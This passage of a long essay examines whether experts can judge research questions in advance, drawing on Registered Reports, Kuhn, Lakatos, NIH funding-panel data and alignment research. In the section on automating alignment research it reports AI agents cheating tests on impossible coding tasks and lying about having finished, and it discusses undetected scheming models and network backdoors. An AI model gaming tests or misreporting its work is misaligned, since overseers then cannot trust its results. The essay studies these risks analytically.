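| C | 18 months | 5 |
| D | 36 months | 9 |

The student can cross out C, because B is both quicker and more interesting. None of the remaining problems is both slower and less interesting than another, so the choice between them depends on how much the student cares about speed and interest. Alon suggests that a new graduate student should start with an easy problem like A, and that a postdoctoral researcher, who has limited time, needs one like B. The head of a new laboratory can take on a big problem like D and split it up. Alon also makes new members of his laboratory wait at least three months before they commit to a problem.

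The chart is only useful if its numbers are good, and Alon says that interest is subjective. He advises researchers to ask what they would work on if they were the only person on earth. This may well make them happier and more persistent. But if the right choice depends on who is choosing, two experts can rank the same questions differently without either being wrong. Low agreement would then not show that they lack taste, and a funder couldn't use one expert's ranking to decide what someone else should work on.

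Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, treats taste as something people can practise. Because it takes so long to find out whether a research idea is good, the main exercise in his *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) is to write down a list of ideas, ask a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. Olah presents this as a quick but noisy substitute for doing the work. Another exercise is to watch what happens when other people try ideas you once had, which lets you learn how some of them turn out without testing them yourself. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he distinguishes taste from technique, such as skill at training models, and says taste is probably harder to develop. He counts choosing good ways to approach a problem as part of taste.

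Nanda gives similar advice. He compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that starts out poor and improves with examples. A mentor can supply many examples quickly, so Nanda tells people to predict what their mentor will say before asking and, if they were wrong, to work out why. He also warns that researchers usually become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions are accurate.

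All of this assumes the mentor is worth copying. A student whose ratings come to match the mentor's has learned the mentor's taste, including the mistakes. In a reply Olah collected, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms, and that his best work was mostly on ideas others had called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this, but pointed out that we hear less from people who ignored their mentors and failed.

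A dated record of someone's judgements is better evidence than advice. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, published such a record in *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (Carlini, 2024). It lists every idea he thought good enough to write down over almost four years, with comments on how each looks in hindsight. He pursued about one in five and got nearly ten papers out of the list, but he also repeatedly passed over ideas that became important. One was to train a network with a "backdoor", so that it gets certain chosen inputs wrong and behaves normally on the rest. He considered working on this in summer 2017 but decided it probably wasn't interesting. Other researchers published the idea later that year.

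Judging by the log, Carlini seems to have been better at noticing good ideas than at choosing among them. Even this is uncertain, because he judged his own work with hindsight and the list leaves out ideas he never thought worth recording. The field was also so new that, as he says, many untried ideas were good. Still, few researchers have published anything that would let other people check their taste.

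### Journals that decide before the results

Some journals have made this kind of early judgement a formal procedure. Reviewers normally read a paper after the study is finished, so they can't easily separate how good the question was from how exciting the answer is. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe Registered Reports, a format which reformers proposed in 2012 to stop results from influencing what gets published. Authors first submit their question, theory, methods and analysis plan. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. After the study, reviewers check only that the authors did what they promised and interpreted the results responsibly. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

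There is good evidence that results matter less in these decisions. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary studies that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary studies but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of the gap may come from researchers choosing Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt. Even so, reviewers evidently approved many questions whose answers would have been hard to publish as ordinary studies.

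It is less clear whether they approved better questions. For *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers. Half of the ordinary papers shared a lead author with a Registered Report, and the rest were on similar topics in the same journals. Before seeing a study's results, reviewers read its introduction and methods and rated things like the novelty of the question and how important the research would be whatever it found.

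The Registered Reports did better on all 19 measures, by an average of 0.46 points on a scale from −4 to +4. The advantage was about one point for the rigour of the methods, but only 0.13 for the novelty of the question and 0.22 for creativity, and both of these smaller differences could be due to chance. So the format seems to be associated with better study design much more than with more original questions. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the Center for Open Science's announcement, *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), says that the causal claim is uncertain for that reason. Several of the researchers also worked at the Center, which promotes the format. The announcement notes that other researchers cite Registered Reports about as often as ordinary papers from the same journals.

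Reviewers may not be selecting questions very strictly. *Editorial Perspective*, an article in favour of Registered Reports, reports that *Cortex* rejects about 10% of them at the first stage, compared with about 90% of ordinary papers. Authors may send in only their best proposals, and reviewers can ask for changes instead of rejecting. But a process that accepts nine proposals in ten mostly tests whether a question is good enough, so it provides little evidence about whether reviewers could pick the best one.

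Early review can also make a question worse. *Registered Reports*, an editorial on some of the first examples of such review, warned that reviewers who want a fair test may demand so many conditions that the result becomes trivial. The salesman version of the question about deceptive models is also trivial, because it is easy to answer and the answer would have little value.

Newer work hasn't changed this picture much. A review presented in June 2026, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, found only limited evidence in psychology. It suggested that registered reports may improve study quality and the reporting of null results, and that these gains may depend on how good the reviewing is. Through *The Registered Revisions Project*, the Center for Open Science is helping journals run randomised trials of a related policy. The most useful test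 of whether reviewers can judge the questions themselves would be to keep their early ratings of importance and check years later whether the studies they rated highest had taught people the most.

### Fields without a paradigm

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives a reason to doubt that such ratings would work equally well in every field. Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field share a *paradigm*, a set of achievements that they treat as models for further work. This helps them choose problems, because they can assume that a problem resembling those already solved has a solution. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools start from different foundations and disagree about which facts matter, so an expert in one school may find a question obviously good while an expert in another finds it pointless.

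Kuhn's account partly supports Polanyi. Kuhn thought students learn what a good problem looks like by working through examples rather than memorising rules, and he acknowledged Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. But on his account the skill comes from the field's shared examples. Someone with decades of experience in a field without such examples might have strong opinions but no special ability to choose good problems.

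Alignment looks much like a field without a paradigm. Some researchers reason about systems that don't exist yet, while others experiment on current models and doubt that such reasoning can be checked. Nanda describes even his own specialty, the study of models' inner workings, as pre-paradigmatic, because researchers can't just memorise a standard method and apply it. Baig and colleagues first found near-chance agreement among safety researchers. We would expect this from Kuhn's account, but poor instructions or closely matched proposals could also produce it.

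Not all of alignment is like this, because once many people use the same benchmark or technique, they can usually agree on what would improve it. But Kuhn pointed out that a paradigm can cut scientists off from important problems that don't fit it, and that pressing problems such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace may not be puzzles in his sense, since they may have no solution. Alignment researchers could likewise come to agree about which puzzles are good, even if solving them would not address the danger they set out to prevent.

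Defenders of expert judgement can reply that researchers don't need to agree about a whole field. On Polanyi's account, they only need to judge their neighbours' work well, and a specialist in deception tests may be a good judge of other deception tests. Defenders can also point to researchers' experience in older fields such as computer security or machine learning, though Nanda warns that taste often carries over badly from other fields. Both replies have some merit, but neither helps much with choosing between specialties.

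Their boldest reply is that every mature field once had no paradigm, and the people who chose the problems that got it started can't have relied on shared criteria. Polanyi believed that only the discoverer can see the problem behind a great discovery, in which case we should expect experts to disagree about the very best questions. That could be true, but it wouldn't help a funder much, because a pioneer and a crank would each propose a question that only they believed in, and the other experts would be equally unimpressed by both.

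## The view that only results show whether a question was well chosen

When a pioneer and a crank each propose a question that nobody else thinks is worth asking, the obvious way to tell them apart is to let both work and see what they find. Some philosophers go further and hold that there is nothing to assess until the results come in. If they are right, value-of-information scores and expert ratings are only guesses about results.

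### Lakatos on hindsight

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the most developed reasons for this view, mainly in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). He assessed whole research programmes instead of single theories or experiments. A programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members agree not to question, a belt of supporting hypotheses that they may change, and a plan for which problems to tackle next. In *History of Science and its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), Lakatos says that this plan influences what scientists work on more than observations that don't fit the programme do. So for Lakatos, judging a choice of question mostly means judging the programme it came from.

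A programme is progressing if changes to it keep leading to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its members only patch it to fit facts they did not predict. Nobody can tell at the start which kind a programme will be. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of particles, seemed for decades to trail a rival that described heat without particles. It overtook its rival only in 1905, when it explained why tiny grains jitter in a liquid. Lakatos added that a programme can lead people to invent supporting theories that no one could have foreseen. He therefore wanted scientists to shelter a promising young programme from stronger competitors for a while.

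The importance of a single experiment can also change long afterwards. In 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons from one kind of radioactive decay have a continuous range of energies. At the time nobody connected this with the conservation of energy. By about 1930 Niels Bohr and others thought it might overturn that law. Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle carries off the missing energy, and as physicists developed his idea, Chadwick's result went back to being an ordinary puzzle. Lakatos concluded that no experiment is crucial when scientists perform it, let alone before.

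These cases show that people can learn very late how much an experiment mattered, but the earlier choice may still have been good or bad when it was made. Someone who turns down a bet at excellent odds has chosen badly even if the bet would have lost, and a funder in 1914 could have chosen well on the evidence available then. Lakatos also picked his cases because opinion about them had reversed, so we can't use them to estimate how often early judgements fail. But he gives a reason to expect early ratings to predict results poorly, which is that an experiment's importance can depend on theories that don't exist yet.

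### Feyerabend's objection

Feyerabend replied to Lakatos in the same volume that a standard applied with hindsight can't guide anyone's choice. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover, so the standard has practical force only if it comes with a time limit. But he objected that, whatever the limit, one could still ask "why not wait a little longer?"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* applies the objection to funders. If they stop paying for degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered, but if they keep paying, the standard makes no difference to what they do. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising anybody, so scientists could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. Feyerabend thought this was hardly different from saying that anything goes. *Musgrave's "Appraisals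 and Advice"* recounts that Lakatos's co-editor Alan Musgrave also disagreed, arguing that a theory of scientific method should give scientists advice. *Imre Lakatos*, which Musgrave co-wrote, treats the problem as still open.

Even a verdict based on results may not last. An earlier version (2016) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a paper that Peter Urbach wrote in 1974 with Lakatos's active help. Urbach compared two programmes that tried to explain why some groups score higher than others on IQ tests. He judged that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with the hereditary one. In 1987 James Flynn reported large differences in IQ scores between generations. The higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers, so heredity couldn't explain the gap. This put the environmental programme ahead, but a funder who had acted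 on Urbach's verdict would already have cut it.

Funders can avoid Feyerabend's objection by treating the time limit as a decision about money, not as a verdict on the programme. Suppose it costs 5 to continue a stalled programme for five more years, one stalled programme in twenty recovers, and a recovery is worth 50. Continuing then returns 2.5 on average, which is less than it costs, so the funder should stop, even though this will sometimes end a programme that would have recovered. But this reasoning requires the funder to estimate a programme's prospects before seeing its results, which the hindsight view was supposed to rule out. The funder also needs to know the recovery rate, which can be learned only if somebody has kept stalled programmes going. So hindsight may be a good way to assess past choices, but funders still have to judge programmes in advance.

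### Questions that rest on a mistake

Some questions have no answer because they assume something false. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travel through a medium called the ether, much as sound travels through air, and some wanted to know how fast the earth moves through it. Supporters of the hindsight view can argue that only work on such a question reveals the mistake, so nobody could have judged the question properly beforehand.

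Albert Michelson first looked for the earth's motion through the ether in 1881, when there were two rival theories of the ether. Augustin Fresnel's theory held that the earth moves through an ether at rest, so there should be an "ether wind" at the surface. George Stokes's theory held that the earth drags the nearby ether along with it, so there should be no wind. Michelson found none and announced that Fresnel's theory was wrong. Hendrik Lorentz then showed that Fresnel's theory predicted only half the effect Michelson had calculated. He also showed that Stokes's theory contradicted itself.

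Michelson tried again in 1887 with Edward Morley and again found almost no sign of an ether wind. Lorentz then suggested that objects change their dimensions as they move through the ether, which would hide the wind. Physicists could agree that the instrument had registered no wind and still disagree about what followed. Lakatos accepted that the experiment was negative but asked, "negative exactly to what?" In 1902, a respected textbook described the ether's existence as almost certain. Physicists came to see the 1887 experiment as a refutation only after Einstein's theory of relativity, which did not require an ether, had explained the result and predicted many new facts.

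The case is a problem for both kinds of early judgement. Going by the textbook, a calculation made in 1902 would have given almost no weight to the possibility that there was no ether, and a panel of experts would probably have done the same. An analyst can treat a doubtful assumption as an uncertainty only if somebody has noticed it. Lakatos thought that scientists often discover a hidden assumption only when someone challenges it.

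The challenge doesn't have to come from people working on the question, though. According to Lakatos, Einstein didn't know about Michelson's experiment and started mainly from Ernst Mach's criticism of Newton, though Lakatos admits that historians dispute this. If he is right, work on a different problem exposed the mistake. Michelson spent decades on ether experiments and never gave up the ether.

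A question that rests on a mistake can also be a good one to work on. Michelson's failure to find the ether wind later became strong support for relativity. He also had to improve his optical instruments to test theories of the ether, and he won the 1907 Nobel Prize for those instruments and the measurements he made with them. Early opinion of the work was mixed. In 1887 Michelson told Lord Rayleigh that he had repeatedly failed to interest his scientific friends in the first experiment. But Lorentz had analysed it in detail, and a letter from Rayleigh about that analysis prompted the second attempt. So at least two leading physicists thought the experiment was worth getting right long before anyone knew what its result would mean.

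### Who will do the work

Whether a question is tractable depends on who is trying to answer it. Polanyi and Alon both told researchers to choose problems that suit them, and in the example of the laboratory's monitor, the better choice depended on how accurate the team's studies were. A sceptic could conclude that a question has no value independent of who works on it, and that we can learn whether it suited a team only by watching the team try to answer it.

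In a hypothetical case, a group of theorists and a group of engineers can each work on one of two questions. The first is whether anyone can prove that some training method never produces a deceptive model, and an answer would be worth 10. The second is whether a test that needs few resources can catch sabotage, and an answer would be worth 6.

| | Theorists' chance of success | Theorists' expected gain | Engineers' chance of success | Engineers' expected gain |
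|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about training | 40% | 4.0 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Test for sabotage | 20% | 1.2 | 70% | 4.2 |

Questions can only be ranked for a particular team, but once the team is fixed, the ranking is clear before any results come in. Similarly, the right dose of a drug depends on the patient's weight, but doctors work it out before they give the drug. Some questions will also be better than others for every team that might take them on. Researchers can fix the team most exactly when it is an AI agent, since the same model can attempt every question with the same budget.

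This reply works less well over long periods, because the answerer's abilities change. Michelson became better at measuring partly because he had chosen a question that required it. AI agents change whenever a company releases a new model, so a ranking of questions made for this year's agents could be wrong for next year's.

Results depend partly on who does the research, which is a bigger problem for people who judge questions by results than for people who judge them in advance. Lakatos believed that with enough resourcefulness and some luck, scientists can keep any theory progressing for a long time even if it is false. He also thought a programme with talented, imaginative supporters was very hard to defeat. If so, a run of good results may be due more to the researchers than to their choice of question. Someone judging in advance can ask how the same team would do on each question, but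 by the time results are in, different teams have usually worked on different questions, and there is no way to tell how much of the difference came from the teams.

### When the results may never come

Physicists eventually learned that there was no ether wind to measure, but alignment researchers may never learn whether some of their questions were well chosen. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps human researchers make the next one safe. The research informs an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

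Bowkis and colleagues are worried that the plan could produce research that is convincing but wrong, even if every agent works honestly. They set aside the possibilities that an agent sabotages the research, or that nobody finds a solution and everyone knows it.

They call tasks with no clear test of success "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The hard ones are those where human judgement is also systematically flawed. One is deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a future model, since nobody can test this by giving a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm. Another is steering a body of research, which includes judging whether a direction is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. So on their account, people are bad at checking research taste.

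Combining evidence is hard for a related reason. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is an even chance that its new agent is scheming. It runs ten studies, which an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the studies are independent and the agent passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a faulty assumption that would let any agent pass. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. Passing an eleventh study with the same assumption would barely change that figure, while passing an equally good study without it would lower the figure to about 5%. The study without the assumption is the better choice, but only a researcher who has noticed the shared assumption can see why.

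All this work informs the decision whether to deploy an AI system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes safety cases, which are common in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In a safety case, a developer gives a structured argument that a system is safe enough, usually before a major decision such as deployment. In most research, people can act on a mistaken conclusion, see what goes wrong and correct it. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer could release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error, and the harm could be catastrophic.

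This description probably fits future systems better than current ones. Developers can release a model in stages and withdraw it if it misbehaves, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. People have only one chance to be right when a system is capable enough to stop them from correcting their mistake.

Human reviewers would check the research before the decision, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors could get past them. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that few people would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and together they can produce more work than reviewers have time to read.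 Eventually some arguments may be too hard for any person to follow.

Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. The companies could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. No comparable figure exists for how often agents misjudge which evidence matters, because producing one would require someone who could reliably spot the misjudgements. The case for expecting more hidden errors from agents than from people therefore rests on plausible reasoning rather than measurement.

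### How much of alignment this covers

Some alignment research is easier to check than this. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that much empirical alignment work looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Anthropic chose to test automated researchers on known alignment failures partly because many of these failures, such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), already have public benchmarks. The resulting paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), covers ten failures and compares the automated researchers with 28 people who had each published on the relevant failure.

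For questions like these, results arrive quickly and show a team which directions were worth taking. But the authors warn that their findings may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. The benchmarks are also only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and the authors did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Good benchmark results therefore don't guarantee that a team chose its questions well by the standard it cares about.

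A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts alignment research with research that makes AI more capable. Capabilities research eventually faces fairly objective measures such as revenue, and people who fail at it can try again. In alignment, the final check may be fallible human judgement. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog rates the chance of understanding alignment well enough in time as low, and the chance of knowing that this has happened as even lower.

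If Bowkis and colleagues are right about the hard part of alignment, a senior researcher there may have had decades of practice in choosing problems with almost no correction. Feedback on that choice is slow even in ordinary projects, and here the outcome may never become clear. Advance calculations are also less reliable, because nobody can check the probabilities that go into them.

The hindsight view has problems at least as serious. A laboratory that refuses to deploy a system doesn't learn whether the system was dangerous. If it deploys one and nothing goes wrong, the research may have made the system safe, the system may have been safe anyway, or it may not have had an opportunity to do harm. A catastrophe would be clearer evidence that something had gone wrong, but investigators would still have to work out which of many research choices was to blame, and there might be nobody able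 to investigate. If only results can show that a question was well chosen, nobody may ever know whether some of the most important questions in alignment were well chosen.

One response is to train or test judgement on questions that do get answered and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues, discussing agents in general, object that nobody can measure how well a skill transfers to a task without a way to score performance on that task. Another response is to split a hard judgement into easier parts. That may help, but some of the parts will still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on tasks that experts can check and non-experts can't, so that the experts' verdict can stand in for the missing result. That would show whether a method helps non-experts catch up with experts,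 but not whether it would help experts with questions that they can't check either.

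## How well funding panels agree and predict results

Funding agencies ask researchers to score proposals before deciding which to pay for, so they have decades of records of experts judging work that nobody has done yet. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 95% of academic medical research funding goes through this process. Usually a few reviewers score each proposal on their own, a panel discusses the more promising ones, and the agency funds the highest-ranked proposals until the money runs out.

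Funding panel records are the largest body of evidence on whether experienced researchers can recognise promising work. They are less direct evidence about choosing questions, because reviewers also see the plan and who would carry it out.

### Agreement between reviewers

In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published an early test of how well reviewers agree. They took 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of which the US National Science Foundation had recently funded and half of which it had rejected. About four new reviewers rated each proposal. The new ratings would have reversed the foundation's decision on 25% of the proposals. Tossing a coin would have reversed 50%, so the three researchers concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on which reviewers it happened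 to get.

Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought that counting reversals made the disagreement sound worse than it was. The old and new average ratings correlated at between 0.60 and 0.66, depending on the field, and he argued that the number of reversals adds no information beyond those correlations. The arithmetic supports him, because if ratings follow a bell curve, two rankings that correlate at 0.62 will put about 29% of proposals in opposite halves. He also noted that the foundation's staff read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, and that the averages would have agreed better with more reviewers.

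A standard formula gives the size of that improvement. If two single reviewers' scores correlate at *r*, the average scores of two separate groups of *n* reviewers correlate at *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). A correlation of 0.62 with four reviewers per group therefore implies a correlation of only about 0.29 between two single reviewers.

Later studies found similar figures. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, analysed applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and collected estimates from other agencies. Hesselberg and colleagues began with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders.

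| Funder | Proposals | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| NIH | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 |

The averages cover about three to five reviewers per proposal. Three of the Norwegian funders would need 8, 9 and 14 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers often treat as good.

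If scores follow a bell curve, a reliability between 0.15 and 0.37 means that two reviewers who each pick the better of two randomly chosen proposals will agree about 55% to 62% of the time. The 53% agreement that Baig and colleagues first found among AI safety researchers is slightly lower.

### A study that found no agreement

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) report the most pessimistic result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They copied NIH's review process and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications, with most reviewers scoring two. They found no agreement among reviewers in either scores or written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the proposed research.

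But NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the study left out the weak ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals:

reliability = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance from reviewers' errors)

If the first variance is 1 and the second is 2, reliability is 0.33. If an agency then keeps only its best proposals and the variance between them falls to 0.1, reliability drops to about 0.05, even though the reviewers are just as careful. Erosheva and colleagues found this effect in real scores. Across the full range of NIH applications, the reliability of one reviewer was 0.34, but when they kept only the best 68% or fewer, their estimate was exactly zero.

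This probably explains much of the result, but perhaps not all of it. Erosheva and colleagues selected the best applications using the same scores whose reliability they then measured, which exaggerates the drop. In the study by Pier and colleagues, other reviewers had selected the applications. If those earlier reviewers were about as reliable as the average score of three NIH reviewers, a rough calculation suggests that the reliability of one reviewer should have fallen from 0.34 to about 0.2. The estimate from the 25 applications was zero, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was only 0.14. That is too few applications to put much weight on the difference.

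Discussion brings the members of a panel into closer agreement with one another, but not with other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports results from several mock panels, using a scale on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Testing whether discussion makes verdicts more reliable therefore requires a second group that works separately.

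### Why reviewers disagree

Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how far their scores were from the average for the same application. This suggests that a few harsh or careless reviewers were not the main source of disagreement. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, although the researchers had predicted that they would agree more. The specialists may notice different problems or belong to rival schools, but the study does not show which explanation is correct.

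In the Norwegian data, reviewers disagreed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences, but the difference was only about 0.07 points on a seven-point scale. An earlier Austrian study found higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences. Neither study found the much greater agreement in mature fields that Kuhn's account of paradigms would lead us to expect. Cole argued in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations* that researchers in every field agree little about work at the frontier, however much they agree about textbook material. If he is right, alignment researchers might continue to disagree about proposals even after their field matures.

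Some studies report much better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which covers a large European Union programme, found that experts' scores were generally very close even before discussion, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. However, reviewers can give similar scores without being able to rank proposals consistently, which is what a funder needs when it has to choose between them. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores but also the lowest reliability, because its applications got similar scores to one another.

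### Predicting what the research will achieve

Reviewers who agree may still be wrong. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha checked reviewers' scores against the results of 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a percentile score, with lower numbers for better applications. Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution.

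After adjusting for the applicant's background, a score about ten percentile points worse went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The difference was greatest for the most successful work, with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. Without the adjustments, the difference in citations was about 20%. So reviewers were partly rewarding a good track record, but applicants' CVs didn't explain most of what the scores predicted.

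Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, since NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Among these, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If someone picked one grant with above-average citations and one with below-average citations, the more cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

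The two findings are compatible. The average grant in the full data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of the standard deviation. A difference of that size would benefit an agency that funds thousands of grants, but it is very little help in choosing between two good proposals.

Both studies also lack results for applications that NIH rejected. Fang and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.09 between scores and results among the top fifth of applications. If results worsen by the same amount with every percentile point, the correlation across all applications would be about 0.4. If results differ mainly among the very best-scored applications, it could be nearer 0.2. Li and Agha found that scores mattered most among the best applications, which suggests the lower figure, but nobody can check this.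 Following up the rejected applicants wouldn't settle it, because researchers without funding usually get less done.

About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data were ones that NIH staff had funded despite scores worse than the 50th percentile. These grants did better than their scores suggested. Staff may have known something the reviewers missed, but a few exceptional cases don't show that staff would do better than reviewers if they made more of the decisions.

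None of these results isolates the choice of question. Citations are a doubtful measure of a question's value, and a grant can do well because the applicant designed clever experiments or ran a good laboratory. Adjusting for past publications partly corrects for the applicant's skill, but reviewers would still get credit for favoring a good plan for a mediocre question.

### Scoring the question apart from the plan

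Between 2010 and early 2025, NIH reviewers gave separate scores for significance, innovation, approach, investigators and environment, and then an overall score for the project's likely impact. The significance score comes closest to measuring the value of the question, and the approach score mostly covers the plan for answering it.

In *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) examined 123,707 applications from 2010 to 2013. Panels discussed 71,651 of them and gave each an overall score from 10 (best) to 90 (worst). The table shows how much the overall score and the odds of funding improved when one criterion improved by a point on its nine-point scale and the others stayed the same.

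| Criterion | Improvement in overall score | Odds of funding multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Significance | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Innovation | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Investigators | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Environment | −0.2 | 0.9 |

So a better plan counted for more than twice as much as a more significant question. Approach scores also varied more between applications, so they had even more influence over which ones won. Reviewers may still have cared just as much about the question. Applicants usually know that they need an important topic, so most may choose one that is good enough, and flaws in a plan are easier to point to than flaws in a question.

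It is also unclear how well reviewers separated significance from approach, since the two scores correlated at 0.72. Researchers who choose important questions may also design better studies, or reviewers who like an application may score it higher on everything. Because the same people gave both scores, the correlation is consistent with either explanation. A better test would have one group of reviewers read only the question and another read only the plan. If the correlation stayed near 0.72, that would show that good questions and good plans tend to occur together. If it fell sharply, part of the original correlation probably came from reviewers' general impressions, though it would probably fall somewhat anyway because different people make different errors.

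Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. Erosheva and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers agree no better, and sometimes worse, on specific criteria such as originality and methodology than on the overall score.

### NIH's new framework

NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which covers most research project applications due since 25 January 2025, makes the separation more explicit by having reviewers give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. Reviewers no longer score the investigators or their institution, and instead say only whether the expertise and resources are sufficient for the project and explain any gaps. NIH hopes this will reduce the influence of reputation.

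NIH's *Reviewer Guide* (2026) sums up the first score, for importance, as "Should it be done?" and the second as "Can it be done well?" To judge importance, reviewers ask how the project would advance the field if the team completed it successfully. This is close to the value of a perfect answer in decision theory, because it ignores the chance of failure. But the two scores aren't completely separate, because importance also covers the rationale for the study and the rigour of the earlier work behind it. A reviewer who doubts the applicant's preliminary data could therefore give the question a lower score.

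The guide also tells reviewers that importance should influence the overall score most, whereas Eblen and colleagues found that rigour predicted the score better. If importance is now the better predictor, that may show only that reviewers followed instructions. To learn whether reviewers have become better at judging questions, NIH would need to compare their agreement on importance before and after the change, and later compare the importance scores with results.

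Reviewers first used NIH's simplified review framework in summer 2025, so it is too early to compare their scores with completed research. *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (NIH, 2026) contains short video interviews with panel chairs about their impressions.

Other changes may make the framework's effects harder to isolate. Since January 2026, NIH has had its institutes weigh reviews together with health priorities, the research workforce and the funds available (NIH, 2025). NIH has also proposed to stop releasing overall scores, even to its own funding staff (*Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes*, 2026). Applicants and staff would still see the written critiques and the scores for individual criteria, but instead of an overall score they would see only whether an application was in the top 25%, in the next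 25%, or not discussed.

The broad categories fit the evidence that small differences between good scores mean little. But NIH says their purpose is to give its staff more room for judgement, and whether that improves decisions depends on how good the staff's judgement is.

### Novel proposals and familiar fields

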